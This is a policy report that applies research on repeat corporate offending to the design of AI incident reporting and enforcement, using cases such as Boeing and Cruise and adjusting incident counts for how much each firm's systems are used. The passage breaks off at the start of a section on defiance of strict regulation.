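# What research on repeat corporate offending implies for AI incident reporting and enforcement

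## What counts as repeat offending and what counts as an AI incident

Corporate recidivism means a firm breaking the law again after a court or regulator has established an earlier violation or the firm has settled one. Researchers have studied it in fields such as bribery, pollution, workplace safety and financial fraud, where governments have kept enforcement records for decades. Very few such records exist for artificial intelligence. Several governments now require AI firms to report certain harmful events and can penalise those that fail to, so their officials will eventually face a new case against a firm that has already settled one.

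A violation is a breach of a legal duty that a court or regulator has found, or that the firm has accepted in a settlement. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, whether or not anyone broke a law. Studies of reoffending count violations, while public lists of AI failures mostly count incidents. Applying the studies to AI therefore requires relating incidents to violations, which is easier with some understanding of how a corporate case works.

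### How a corporate case runs

A case starts when an inspector, an employee, a victim or a journalist notices something, or when the firm reports itself. American prosecutors try hard to encourage self-reporting. Under a policy the Justice Department announced in March 2026, in *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*, they will decline to charge a firm that discloses its misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. The policy does not cover antitrust cases. The department has also run a pilot scheme that pays whistleblowers up to 30 percent of the net proceeds forfeited in some cases, according to *Promoting Corporate Criminal Accountability*, its summary of its work from 2021 to 2025.

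Investigation comes next, and the firm does much of it. The Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the manual that federal prosecutors follow, explains that several departments may share responsibility for a decision, the records may sit in several countries, and the people who knew may have left. Prosecutors therefore reward a firm that investigates itself and hands over the facts, provided it names everyone involved. The firm is liable for a crime an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the firm's benefit, even if company policy forbade it. Because this liability depends on a person's crime, a harmful output from an AI model is not an offence in itself. A prosecutor would have to find someone who, say, lied about the model or knowingly released it in breach of a criminal law.

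The case then follows one or more of three tracks. In criminal enforcement, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a convicted firm can lose its government contracts as well as being fined. In civil enforcement, a government body sues for a money penalty or a court order and only has to show that its case is more likely than not to be true. In regulatory enforcement, an agency uses its statutory powers to act directly, for example by issuing an order, imposing a fine or withdrawing a licence, often without going to court first. The boundary between civil and regulatory action is blurred in practice, and one event can lead to action on all three tracks. A firm's past affects the choice of track. The Justice Department tells prosecutors that non-criminal sanctions may be inappropriate for a firm that has a pattern of wrongdoing, or that received such sanctions before and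 did not put things right.

Most of the vocabulary concerns the last stage, resolution:

- **Guilty plea.** The firm admits the offence in court and a conviction follows.
- **Deferred prosecution agreement (DPA).** Prosecutors file a charge in court but hold off pursuing it, and drop it later if the firm keeps its terms.
- **Non-prosecution agreement (NPA).** Prosecutors file no charge, and the two sides keep the agreement between themselves. Lawyers had used both labels loosely until the Justice Department (2008) tied them to whether prosecutors file charges.
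- **Consent order.** The firm settles with a regulator in a civil case and accepts binding rules on its future conduct, often without admitting anything.
- **Monitor.** An outsider goes into the firm under a settlement to check and report on its compliance. The firm may have to pay for this itself, as the GAO (2009), the audit office of the US Congress, noted.

Boeing's case includes all five, although the plea and the monitor were only proposed. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a DPA with it at the same time. On the civil side, Boeing consented to an order from the SEC, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, and paid a $200 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

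The Justice Department's public case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, gives the dates of what followed. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had breached the DPA by failing to build and enforce a proper compliance programme. That July the department and Boeing proposed a guilty plea with an independent monitor. The judge rejected it in December, partly because Boeing would have had a veto over the choice of monitor. In May 2025 the department and Boeing signed an NPA instead. The timing was unusual, since the charge had been on file for four years and prosecutors needed the court's permission to drop it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge reluctantly gave that permission. He objected that Boeing would now pick its own compliance consultant, and wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability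 needed to keep the flying public safe. But he held that he had no authority to refuse on that ground. An appeals court turned down the victims' families in 2026.

### When a second case is a repeat

Boeing counts as a repeat offender if researchers count broken agreements, but not if they count only new convictions. It breached its settlement with the Justice Department because its compliance programme was deficient, but the department did not charge a second fraud. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, counts under both definitions. It breached a 2019 deferred prosecution agreement over foreign bribery, and in 2023 the Justice Department made it plead guilty and pay more than $206 million.

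The look-back period is the number of years of past violations that count when an official decides whether a new one is a repeat. The Justice Department has no sharp cut-off, but its prosecutors generally give less weight to a criminal resolution more than ten years older than the new conduct, and to a civil or regulatory one more than five years older. They also check whether the misconduct happened after the earlier resolution. If misconduct from 2019 comes to light after a 2022 settlement, the firm has a longer record than anyone knew, but it has not offended again in the sense used here, because the misconduct came before the settlement.

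### Incidents that break no law

AI trackers cover a much wider range of events. In the best-known ones, such as the AI Incident Database, members of the public voluntarily submit alleged incidents, and editors filter and publish them (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). This 55 percent rise is weak evidence that firms are obeying the law less, because an event can be listed without anyone finding a breach. The count also isn't adjusted for exposure, meaning how much of an activity a firm carries out, such as hours of use or miles driven. If incidents doubled while use grew tenfold, the rate of incidents would have fallen.

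Definitions of an incident vary too. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. This includes harm to health, property, communities or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, so some incidents under this definition are already violations. The OECD calls potential harm a "hazard". Wei and Heim also count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. In what follows, "incident" refers only to events that caused harm, and near misses are named separately.

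"Near miss" has another meaning in American criminal practice. Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026), a law firm's guide to the March 2026 policy, uses the term for a company whose self-report almost qualified for a declination. Such a company gets a non-prosecution agreement with no monitor.

Legislators have added their own terms for the events that firms must report. The EU AI Act uses "serious incident", while California, New York and Illinois use "critical safety incident". Schwab and colleagues, citing earlier work that compares the EU and California, note that the Californian term has no direct counterpart in the EU regime.

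### How an incident becomes a violation

An AI incident and the violation connected with it can be separate events, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company backed by General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash within a day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and to update the report on the tenth day. Cruise gave the agency a video that showed the dragging, but left the dragging out of both written reports.

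Both of Cruise's settlements penalised it for the omission, not for the crash itself. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million penalty, a plan to correct its reporting, and regular reports on its operations, including the miles its cars drove in each zip code. NHTSA expressly left its investigation of the driving system open. In November, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with a $500,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Someone counting settlements would find two within about two months and might classify Cruise as a repeat offender, although both came from the same crash and the same reports.

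Whoever designs a regime has to choose which incidents, and which responses to incidents, the law will treat as violations. If every incident were a violation, the firm with the most users would very likely have the longest record of offending, however careful it was, and firms would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems can be designed for learning from accidents or for holding firms accountable, and that few do both, because the prospect of a fine deters people from reporting. The usual compromise is to penalize things the firm controls, such as failing to report, failing to correct a known fault, or breaching an order.

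Suppose a developer (the firm that builds an AI system) sells hospitals a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A hospital that uses it is a deployer. After a software update, the model starts to underrate chest pain in younger women. One evening a nurse spots the error and overrules the model, which is a near miss. A week later nobody spots the error, and a patient waits five hours and suffers lasting heart damage, which is an AI incident. If the law requires firms to report serious harm promptly and truthfully and to fix faults they know about, the legal outcome depends on what the developer did before and after the injury.

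| What the developer did | Violation? | Where the case might go |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the update properly, reported the injury on time and withdrew the update | No | No penalty; the incident stays on record, and the patient may still sue |
| Fixed the fault but never reported the injury | Yes, failure to report | A regulator's fine or a consent order |
| Reported the injury but concealed complaints from two other hospitals | Yes, a false report | Possibly a criminal charge, ending in a plea or a DPA |
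| Heard about the near miss and left the update running | Yes, failure to correct a known fault | A civil suit or a regulator's order |
| Signed a consent order to withdraw the update, then switched it back on | Yes, breach of an order | Court enforcement and a heavier penalty, as a repeat |

Only the last row is recidivism, because only there has the developer already settled a violation. If the developer then complies with the consent order, but a year later an unrelated fault injures another patient and the developer reports the injury the same day, it has had a second incident but not a second violation. The hospital could face a case of its own, for example if it had ignored the nurse's warning or used the model on children when the developer had approved it only for adults.

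### Who receives reports and brings cases

No single body does this for AI. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and many other products, while national authorities oversee most other AI systems. In the United States, some states have passed reporting laws for the most advanced developers, and their attorneys general can take firms to court. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive conduct by AI firms, as it can with most other businesses. Other regulators oversee particular industries, as NHTSA did with Cruise, and the Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that four in five of the bodies involved had mandates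 older than general-purpose AI. A firm's record may therefore be scattered across agencies that have never had to share information about AI.

### The steps of the job

Designing a regime, or judging an existing one, goes roughly in this order:

1. Read the evidence on how often firms reoffend and why, with an eye to what each study counted.
2. Decide which events firms must report, who must report them and how quickly.
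3. Link each incident to the firms responsible, across subsidiaries and changes of name, and define what makes a violation a repeat.
4. Decide how much of the record to publish.
5. When a firm has committed a violation, choose the form of the settlement and its terms.
6. Decide whether the firm needs a monitor, and who appoints and pays that person.
7. Set higher penalties for repeat violations, which is possible only if the record from step 3 is sound.
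8. Test whether violations and harm have fallen, allowing for exposure and for changes in how readily firms report.

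## How common repeat offending is and how the counts mislead

The American criminologist Edwin Sutherland published the first large count of corporate offending in 1949. He collected the criminal, civil and regulatory decisions made from 1890 to 1940 against the 70 largest manufacturing, mining and mercantile companies in the United States, covering 45 years per company on average. Courts or agencies had held most of the companies responsible for at least one violation, and some had enough violations to count as chronic offenders. But these totals aren't adjusted for the large amount of business a giant company does in 45 years.

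*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, the oldest of which is Sutherland's book. Each study had to examine civil, regulatory or criminal violations, cover at least five years, and be in English or Dutch. An initial search of eight databases in 2017 and 2018 found 72 candidates, of which 12 met these criteria. In 2024 the team searched again, asked prominent researchers what was missing, and followed up studies mentioned in the ones they already had.

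Of the 33 studies, 27 followed the same firms throughout (a panel design). The other six collected violations over several years without tracking the same firms, so they can't show whether a given firm got better or worse. The samples range from 19 coal companies to 4,621 firms. Most cover large American companies, and none of the studies deals with AI.

### The four dimensions of a corporate criminal career

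Kluin and colleagues sort the findings under four headings taken from research on individual criminals. Participation is whether a firm offends at all. Frequency is how often it offends in a given period. Crime mix covers the types of offence, how serious they are, and whether the firm specialises. Duration is the time from the first offence to the last.

The share of firms found to have offended depends heavily on what researchers count. In one Dutch study, inspectors recorded 11,079 violations between 2007 and 2021 at 567 chemical firms subject to the EU's Seveso rules on major accidents, or nearly 20 per firm. Simpson and colleagues (2025) followed 3,385 large American companies from 1996 to 2013 and counted alleged accounting fraud, bribery, anticompetitive behaviour and environmental offences. Most had no case against them. That doesn't necessarily mean the American companies were more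 law-abiding, because an inspector on a routine visit usually works through a checklist and notes every standard the site fails to meet, whereas a fraud case exists only if somebody decides to bring one. AI regulators will also have to choose what to count. If they record every late or incomplete report as a violation, most developers may soon have one, but if they count only prosecutions, hardly any will.

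The studies agree much more closely on frequency. They find that a small number of firms commit a large share of the violations. Of the 567 Dutch chemical firms, 63 (11.11 percent) committed 33.60 percent of the violations that inspectors detected, or about 59 violations each, roughly four a year. Bartlett and colleagues (2020) found that a third of the offending Australian corporate groups (parent companies together with their subsidiaries) had committed 76.4 percent of the offences.

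Hunter (2023) studied 2,952 companies that the Environment Agency had pursued in England between 2000 and 2016. About 18 percent of them (528) were repeat offenders, and these committed half of the violations (2,442 out of 4,866), an average of 4.6 each. The other 2,424 companies committed the remaining 2,424 violations, so they had exactly one each. The sample contains only companies that had offended at least once, so the 18 percent is a share of known offenders, not of all companies.

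There is little evidence on whether firms repeat one type of offence or commit several, because most researchers studied only one or two types. Only one of the 33 studies compared predictors across several types. It found that mostly the same factors predicted all of them, with some exceptions for antitrust. Kluin and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of older data on 1,415 violations by 582 corporations, which scored each industry by how varied its offences were. The scores ranged from 0.42 in oil refining to 0.95 in metal products, and most industries had varied offences. The pattern affects which remedy is suitable, because a firm that keeps breaking one rule may lack the expertise to follow it, while a firm that breaks many different rules more likely has a problem with its management or culture.

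To study how long offending lasts, several teams have used a statistical method that groups firms with similar histories. Simpson and colleagues found that nearly 85 percent of their companies never or almost never offended, 12.5 percent offended occasionally, and 2.9 percent offended often but less over time. The Dutch chemical firms fell into seven groups. Three stayed below two violations a year, while another group's yearly average fell from 9.5 to 3 and another's rose from 1 to 5.5. A regulator that never revised its list of bad firms would keep watching some that had improved and miss others that had become worse.

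How much of this carries over to AI depends on the type of firm. Thousands of hospitals, banks and employers use AI systems, and a minority of them will probably account for a large share of the violations. Far fewer companies build the most advanced models. If there were eight, the worst 11 percent would be less than one company, so regulators would learn little from a concentration figure and would have to look at each developer's record.

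### The share of cases that involve repeat offenders

Lisa Monaco, then second-in-command at the US Justice Department, estimated in *Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (2021) that between 10 and 20 percent of the department's recent significant corporate criminal resolutions involved companies that had already reached a resolution with it. This is a share of resolutions rather than companies, and it excludes resolutions with companies whose only earlier case was with another body, such as a state regulator.

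That distinction greatly changes the result, as an American study of listed companies shows. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin (2021) started with 384 federal prosecutions between 2001 and 2018, counting deferred and non-prosecution agreements as prosecutions. They matched each defendant to its parent company where they could and merged cases about the same misconduct. This left 348 prosecutions of 272 parent companies, of which 221 appeared once and 51 more than once. One can calculate three different "recidivism rates" from these numbers.

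| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of prosecuted companies faced prosecution again? | 51 of 272 companies | 19% |
| What share of prosecutions were a company's second or later? | 76 of 348 prosecutions | 22% |
| What share of prosecutions concerned a company with more than one? | 127 of 348 prosecutions | 36% |

The Justice Department's estimate measures roughly the same thing as the middle row, so the two sources roughly agree. All three rates may be too high for this report's purposes, because Lund and Sarin count any company prosecuted more than once, even if all of its misconduct came before the first settlement.

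Lund and Sarin also report that repeat offenders' share of prosecutions rose steeply, from 7 percent in 2010 to 28 percent in 2011 and 50 percent in 2015. Some increase was inevitable, because the data included only a year or so of earlier cases for a company prosecuted in 2002. Lund and Sarin accept this, but argue that it wouldn't produce such a sudden jump.

That seems right, but the jump has other possible explanations. The numbers are small. The data average about 19 prosecutions a year, so if 2010 and 2011 were typical, repeat cases rose from one or two to about five. Prosecutors also pursued the big banks much harder after the financial crisis. They had brought only 34 cases against financial institutions from 2001 to 2007, but by 2015 UBS had settled five times and Barclays three. The figures are good evidence that prosecutors were dealing with the same companies more often, but it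 is much less certain that those companies had started to offend more.

The type of case researchers collect also affects which firms they see. Claypool (2023), testifying for the campaign group Public Citizen, said that repeat offenders with leniency agreements from the Justice Department (DPAs and NPAs) were overwhelmingly large multinationals, while smaller corporations were more likely to be prosecuted. The firms in a study will therefore be mostly large if it covers only these agreements and mostly small if it covers only convictions.

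### Counts and rates

The most common finding about participation across the 33 studies is that larger companies are more likely to offend. Lund and Sarin found that repeat offenders were much larger than one-time offenders and paid smaller fines relative to their size. They also cite a Public Citizen report in which 36 of 38 repeat offenders were on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. These findings do not necessarily mean that large companies are worse behaved.

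An earlier study by Simpson and colleagues (2007) suggests otherwise. It followed 67 American paper, oil and steel companies from 1995 to 2000. Companies with more facilities had more environmental violations but lower violation rates. For example, a company with 40 mills and 20 violations would have five times as many violations as a company with 4 mills and 4 violations, but half as many per mill.

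The right measure depends on the purpose. If a regulator has ten inspectors and wants to prevent as many injuries as possible, the count is useful, because the company with 20 violations is probably hurting more people. Lund and Sarin similarly argue that the social harm of a crime generally grows with the size of the firm. But calling a firm a repeat offender, and punishing it more severely as a result, implies that it is more careless or dishonest than other firms, and the regulator needs a rate to judge whether it is.

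The Justice Department has adopted a rough version of this correction. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (2022), Monaco told prosecutors to compare the history of a company in a highly regulated industry with those of similar companies to see whether it is an outlier. This helps in industries with many similar companies, such as banking, but is harder to do in advanced AI, where one developer may have far more users than any of its rivals.

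### A bad record and a worsening one

Simpson and Schell (2009) studied 55 American paper, oil and steel companies from 1990 to 2000, using violations found by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. Companies with more past violations than others went on to have more later ones. But when the researchers followed the same companies over time, they found fewer violations in the later years.

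Both findings can be true. Suppose one company has 14 violations this year and 9 next year, while another has 4 and then 1. The first-year figures correctly predict which company will have more violations next year, even though both companies improve.

The inspections might have caused the improvement, since a newly cited company has good reason to repair its machines. The improvement might also be partly luck. If a company's violations vary around a steady average, an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes at the company. An AI regulator could easily make the mistake of crediting its own intervention when it opens a case after a developer's worst quarter and sees fewer incidents in the next.

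Regulators can reasonably use past violations to decide which firms to inspect first. But showing that a firm is getting worse, or that earlier penalties failed, takes several years of data on that firm.

### Violations that nobody detected

Official records contain only the violations that someone found, so counts of repeat offending depend on what each inspection covered. *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* follows 91 frequently cited standards at American manufacturing plants. Few later violations were formally labeled "repeat". That low count can mislead, because OSHA runs separate health and safety inspections, and an inspector checking machine guards may never measure the fumes. When the researchers looked for health violations only in later health inspections, and for safety violations only in later safety inspections, the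 rate of re-violation was considerably higher for some standards.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a developer settles a case about a model that gave dangerous medical advice, and the next audit tests only whether hackers can steal the model. Passing that audit wouldn't show that the medical problem has stayed fixed, so a regulator shouldn't count that year as one without a repeat offense.

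Inspectors also vary in how strict they are. Jung and Makowsky (2013), in *The Determinants of Federal and State Enforcement of Workplace Safety Regulations*, analysed 1.6 million OSHA inspections from 1990 to 2010. State agencies found fewer violations, and fewer serious ones, as unemployment rose. Anyone who looked only at the totals might think workplaces became safer in recessions. Larger companies also received more lenient treatment in several respects, which would make their records look better than they should. Prosecutors may have the opposite bias, because a case against a famous company brings them more attention, as Lund and Sarin point out. The two biases do not necessarily cancel out.

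Detection can by itself create a pattern of repeat violations. When inspectors find a serious violation, they usually return to see whether the firm has fixed it, and they may find something else on that visit. A firm that is not revisited is less likely to have a second violation recorded. Kluin and colleagues warn that violation counts therefore partly measure the behaviour of regulators.

AI firms will have to detect many of their own incidents, because often only the developer or deployer can see what the system did. If two developers each cause ten incidents in a year, one might review its logs carefully and find eight, while the other barely looks and finds two. If both report everything they find, the careful developer's record will be four times as long. A regulator that treats the number of reports as a measure of bad conduct would penalize that developer for finding more of its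 incidents.

### Two developers with the same incident rate

Size alone can strongly affect a developer's record. Suppose the law treats any developer with two incidents in a year as a repeat offender. Two developers offer similar chatbots, and each product causes one reportable incident per 500 million hours of use on average. If people use the larger developer's chatbot for 1 billion hours a year and the smaller developer's for 100 million, the expected number of incidents is 2.0 a year for the larger developer and 0.2 for the smaller one. The larger developer would therefore count as a repeat offender in an average year, even though both products have the same incident rate.

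Actual numbers vary around the expected ones. If incidents happen independently of each other and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count. Writing λ for the expected number, the chance of no incidents is e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718, and the chance of exactly one is λ × e^(−λ). The chance of two or more is whatever remains:

P(two or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) − λ × e^(−λ)

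For the larger developer, the chance of no incidents is e^(−2.0), or about 13.5 percent, and the chance of exactly one is 27.1 percent, which leaves about 59 percent for two or more. For the smaller developer, the chances of none and exactly one are 81.9 and 16.4 percent, which leaves about 1.8 percent for two or more. The larger developer is therefore about 34 times as likely to fall under the rule, even though it is no more dangerous per hour of use.

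A longer look-back period makes the rule less useful still:

| Period | Larger developer: expected incidents | Chance of two or more | Smaller developer: expected incidents | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.0 | 59% | 0.2 | 1.8% |
| Three years | 6.0 | 98% | 0.6 | 12% |
| Five years | 10.0 | More than 99.9% | 1.0 | 26% |

Over five years, the larger developer is almost certain to qualify as a repeat offender. Even if it halved its incident rate, it would have a 26 percent chance of two or more incidents in a single year, about 15 times the smaller developer's chance.

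Counting only violations, such as failures to report an incident on time, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The larger developer must file ten times as many reports, so it will miss about ten times as many deadlines if both firms are equally careful.

A better rule would compare each developer's incidents with the number expected for its exposure. The larger developer has about a 1.7 percent chance of six or more incidents in a year, and the smaller developer has about the same chance of two or more. A regulator might therefore look more closely at the larger developer after six incidents and the smaller one after two. It should still be careful about inferring safety from a small firm's clean record. If the smaller developer's product became five times as dangerous, its expected number of incidents would rise to 1.0 a year, but it would still have a 37 percent chance of a year without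 any.

These calculations assume that incidents are independent, but AI incidents often won't be. A single faulty update can cause dozens of injuries in a week across every hospital that uses the model. The regulator would do better to group incidents by underlying cause and count the causes, while recording the injuries separately as a measure of harm.

The same arithmetic can show whether real repeat offenders were just unlucky. In Hunter's data, 18 percent of the companies offended more than once. If every company had faced the same steady risk, a group of that size would have averaged about 2.1 violations each. The repeat offenders averaged 4.6, so chance alone can't explain their records. Company size might explain much of the difference, since Hunter also found that larger companies were more likely to offend. Closer scrutiny after a first offence might also explain much of it.

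### The exposure data a regulator would need

The mileage reports that Cruise agreed to in its consent order are a precedent for collecting exposure data. For other AI systems, a regulator would need at least the following from each developer or large deployer:

- The amount of use in each reporting period, broken down by model and version, so that the regulator can match an incident to the version that caused it.
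- A breakdown by type of use. An hour of medical advice carries different risks from an hour of help with homework, and a developer that sells mainly to hospitals would look unfairly bad next to one that sells mainly to schools.
- The amount of work that the system does without a person checking each step.
- The share of use that the firm monitors, and how it looks for incidents, so that the regulator can tell a safe firm from one that isn't looking.

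Researchers have calculated corporate violation rates per facility or per employee, but an AI developer with a few thousand employees can serve hundreds of millions of people. Violations per hour of use would suit a chatbot. For a system that works alone on long tasks, violations per completed task or per action might be better, since one request can set off many hours of activity. The regulator should choose the unit for each type of system in advance, because firms would otherwise pick whichever one made their own rate look lowest.

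Some developers won't have these figures, because anyone can download their models and run them on their own computers without the developer knowing. The regulator could collect usage data from cloud companies and large deployers, but it would miss private use. If its incident count included harm from private use, the incident rate it calculated would be too high.

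## Why firms reoffend after a settlement

Most of the evidence on this question comes from studies of why firms offend at all. Researchers have looked for features that frequent offenders share, such as falling profits or many subsidiaries. Far fewer have followed firms from a settlement to the next violation to find out what went wrong in between. The explanations below therefore assume that whatever led a firm to break the law the first time was still there after it settled. That is often plausible, because a settlement may change little beyond the firm's finances, but researchers have rarely tested it.

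### The penalty is smaller than the gain

A firm that cares only about money will break a law whenever it expects to profit from doing so. To deter such a firm, a government has to meet this condition:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose a developer can save $10 million by skipping safety tests that the law requires, and the regulator catches one such violation in ten. If the penalty is $50 million, the expected cost is $5 million, so skipping the tests is profitable. The regulator could make it unprofitable by raising the penalty above $100 million, or by keeping it at $50 million and catching more than one violation in five.

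The condition applies to second violations as well as first ones, because it doesn't depend on what the firm has already paid. The firm faces the same calculation as before unless the settlement raised the chance of detection, increased the next penalty, or reduced the gain from another violation.

Economists often recommend a different penalty, equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. If skipping the tests causes $40 million of harm on average and the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty would be $400 million. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* lists several obstacles to setting fines this way. It is hard to put a price on 86 deaths, the resulting fine might bankrupt the firm, and statutes cap many fines, as they do for AI firms.

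In *The Cost of Doing Business*, a draft of the same study, Lund and Sarin (2020) give figures showing that repeat offenders are larger than one-time offenders but pay less relative to their size. Repeat offenders paid an average of about $256 million per prosecution, compared with $122 million for one-time offenders. The second and third columns of the table show penalties relative to company size. The last two columns use the same data but divide the average penalty by the average company size.

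| Penalty as a share of | One-time offenders, average of each case's share | Repeat offenders, average of each case's share | One-time offenders, average penalty ÷ average size | Repeat offenders, average penalty ÷ average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 16.84% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.04% |
| Annual revenue | 19.28% | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.41% |
| Stock market value | 19.67% | 0.42% | 0.57% | 0.28% |

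By the first method, repeat offenders paid roughly one eightieth as much as one-time offenders relative to their assets. By the second, they paid about a fifth as much, and there was little difference relative to revenue. The first method gives every case equal weight, so a tiny company with an enormous penalty can dominate the average. That probably happened here, because one-time offenders' penalties averaged 16.84 percent of assets, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 188 percentage points. A single company that paid 28 times its assets would produce a spread that wide and account for about three quarters of the average. The data support the claim that repeat offenders pay less relative to their assets, but "one eightieth" probably exaggerates how lenient prosecutors are with them.

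The figures also don't show that small penalties cause reoffending, because a firm's size alone could produce both the low percentages and the repeat cases. When one subsidiary of a huge bank pays bribes, the fine will usually be small compared with the whole bank, and the bank's other subsidiaries have many chances to offend later.

Between the same companies' first and second cases, the average penalty barely changed, from $223 million to $224 million, and as a share of assets it fell from 0.28 to 0.18 percent. A company that expected a much heavier second penalty would usually have been wrong. Lund and Sarin suggest that penalties may not have risen because the later crimes were unrelated to the first, companies got better at negotiating, or prosecutors had a ceiling in mind.

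Kluin and colleagues describe the evidence for deterrence in the 33 studies they reviewed as limited. Three found that certain changes in the law, or criminal rather than civil or regulatory sanctions, reduced the risk of reoffending. Two studies of environmental offences found that sanctions made little difference.

### Pressure to perform and poor finances

A settlement doesn't usually lower anyone's sales target. A manager who is about to miss one can still meet it by postponing maintenance or cutting a test short, and the harm may not appear until after the manager has left the job.

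Several studies support this account. Block and colleagues (2006) followed 198 large American manufacturers through the 1990s, and Mishina and colleagues (2010) studied 194 in the 1980s. Kluin and colleagues cite both as evidence that poor results, poor prospects and shareholder pressure are associated with more offending. But other studies in the review found that growing or profitable companies committed more of some kinds of offense. Simpson (1986), who studied 52 manufacturers from 1928 to 1981, found that higher industry profitability, on one measure, was associated with a larger number of trivial antitrust violations but fewer serious ones.

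The findings may be consistent if the pressure to offend comes from the gap between a firm's results and its owners' expectations. A company growing by 20 percent a year could be under great pressure if it had promised investors 40 percent. But this account can explain offending by both failing and thriving companies, so it predicts little unless researchers measure expectations before the violation.

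*Building Better Compliance*, a response to Lund and Sarin's article, suggests that resistance to the law might even become the norm in an industry under unusual economic stress. If so, a heavy fine could backfire if a firm pays it from its safety budget. This worry is reasonable, but it is an inference from the studies of poor performance, which did not test it.

### Size, subsidiaries and weak control from the centre

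In a large corporate group, the people who sign a settlement may work several levels of management above those who broke the law. The lawyers at head office learn from the settlement, while a subsidiary in another country carries on as before or makes a similar mistake for the first time.

In Bartlett and colleagues' Australian study of 33 parent companies and their 1,908 subsidiaries, wholly owned subsidiaries committed most of the offences. Prechel and Zheng (2016), also in the review, followed 73 large American companies in finance, insurance and real estate and found that those with more subsidiaries were more likely to face allegations from the SEC. In their study and an earlier one of 464 companies, a firm's age was unrelated to financial misconduct once the researchers accounted for the firm's complexity.

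Both findings may arise simply because subsidiaries do most of a group's work and a group with more of them has more chances to offend. Kluin and colleagues also suggest shared culture and differences in local law as possible reasons. To show that weak control is the cause, researchers would need to compare groups of similar size and activity that differ in how closely they supervise their subsidiaries.

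### Compliance programmes that exist on paper

Settlements often require a firm to improve its compliance programme, its internal system for preventing and detecting violations. The firm can do much of this quickly by writing a policy, hiring a compliance officer, opening a hotline and making everyone take a course. But the programme will achieve little if the people who control budgets and deadlines can ignore the compliance officer, and an official who reads only the documents may not notice this.

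US officials found that Boeing's deficient compliance programme breached its 2021 agreement. Some evidence also suggests that a company's formal structures are a poor guide to its conduct. Kesner and colleagues (1986) studied 384 of the largest American companies and found no relationship between the presence of outsiders on the board and antitrust offending, although independent directors are supposed to restrain management.

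*The Ethics of Deferred Prosecution Agreements for MNEs Culpable of Foreign Corruption* (De Vita and Vozza, 2024) examined multinational companies that had settled bribery cases. It found no evidence that the agreements, which often require compliance reforms, prevent reoffending. This doesn't show that the reforms fail. Testing them would require a comparison with similar companies that did not sign such agreements, which is difficult because prosecutors don't hand out agreements at random.

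Hindsight also distorts judgements of compliance programmes. After a second violation, almost any programme seems to have existed only on paper, while a luckier firm with an equally empty programme goes unnoticed.

### Shareholders pay and managers do not

The company pays the fine, so its shareholders bear the cost. The manager who approved the violation may already have collected a bonus for the results it produced. Lund and Sarin doubt that fines lead shareholders to demand better control, as they should in theory. They argue that an investor with a small stake has little reason to investigate, and one who holds shares in hundreds of companies may not mind an occasional fine if the risk-taking raises overall returns. They add that share prices tend to recover quickly after news of an investigation or charges.

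Prosecutors seldom make up for this by charging individuals. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* uses data from the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who found that only 34 percent of the deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 came with charges against any individual. Of the 414 people charged, most were low-level employees, and 30.9 percent went to prison.

This shows that managers are rarely punished, but not that firms reoffend as a result. The most relevant evidence in Kluin and colleagues' review is Simpson and Koper's 1997 study of 43 manufacturers, in which antitrust offending fell after a change of chief executive. Replacing the person in charge may therefore help, but a new chief executive often brings a new strategy and new auditors, and any of these could have caused the drop. A stronger test would compare later violations at firms where prosecutors charged a senior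 manager with those at similar firms where they charged only the company.

### Strict regulation provokes defiance

Some criminologists argue that enforcement can make conduct worse. If managers see a regulator as overzealous or unfair, they may stop treating its rules as legitimate and start looking for ways around them. A settlement could have this effect, particularly if staff believe the firm signed only to avoid a trial.

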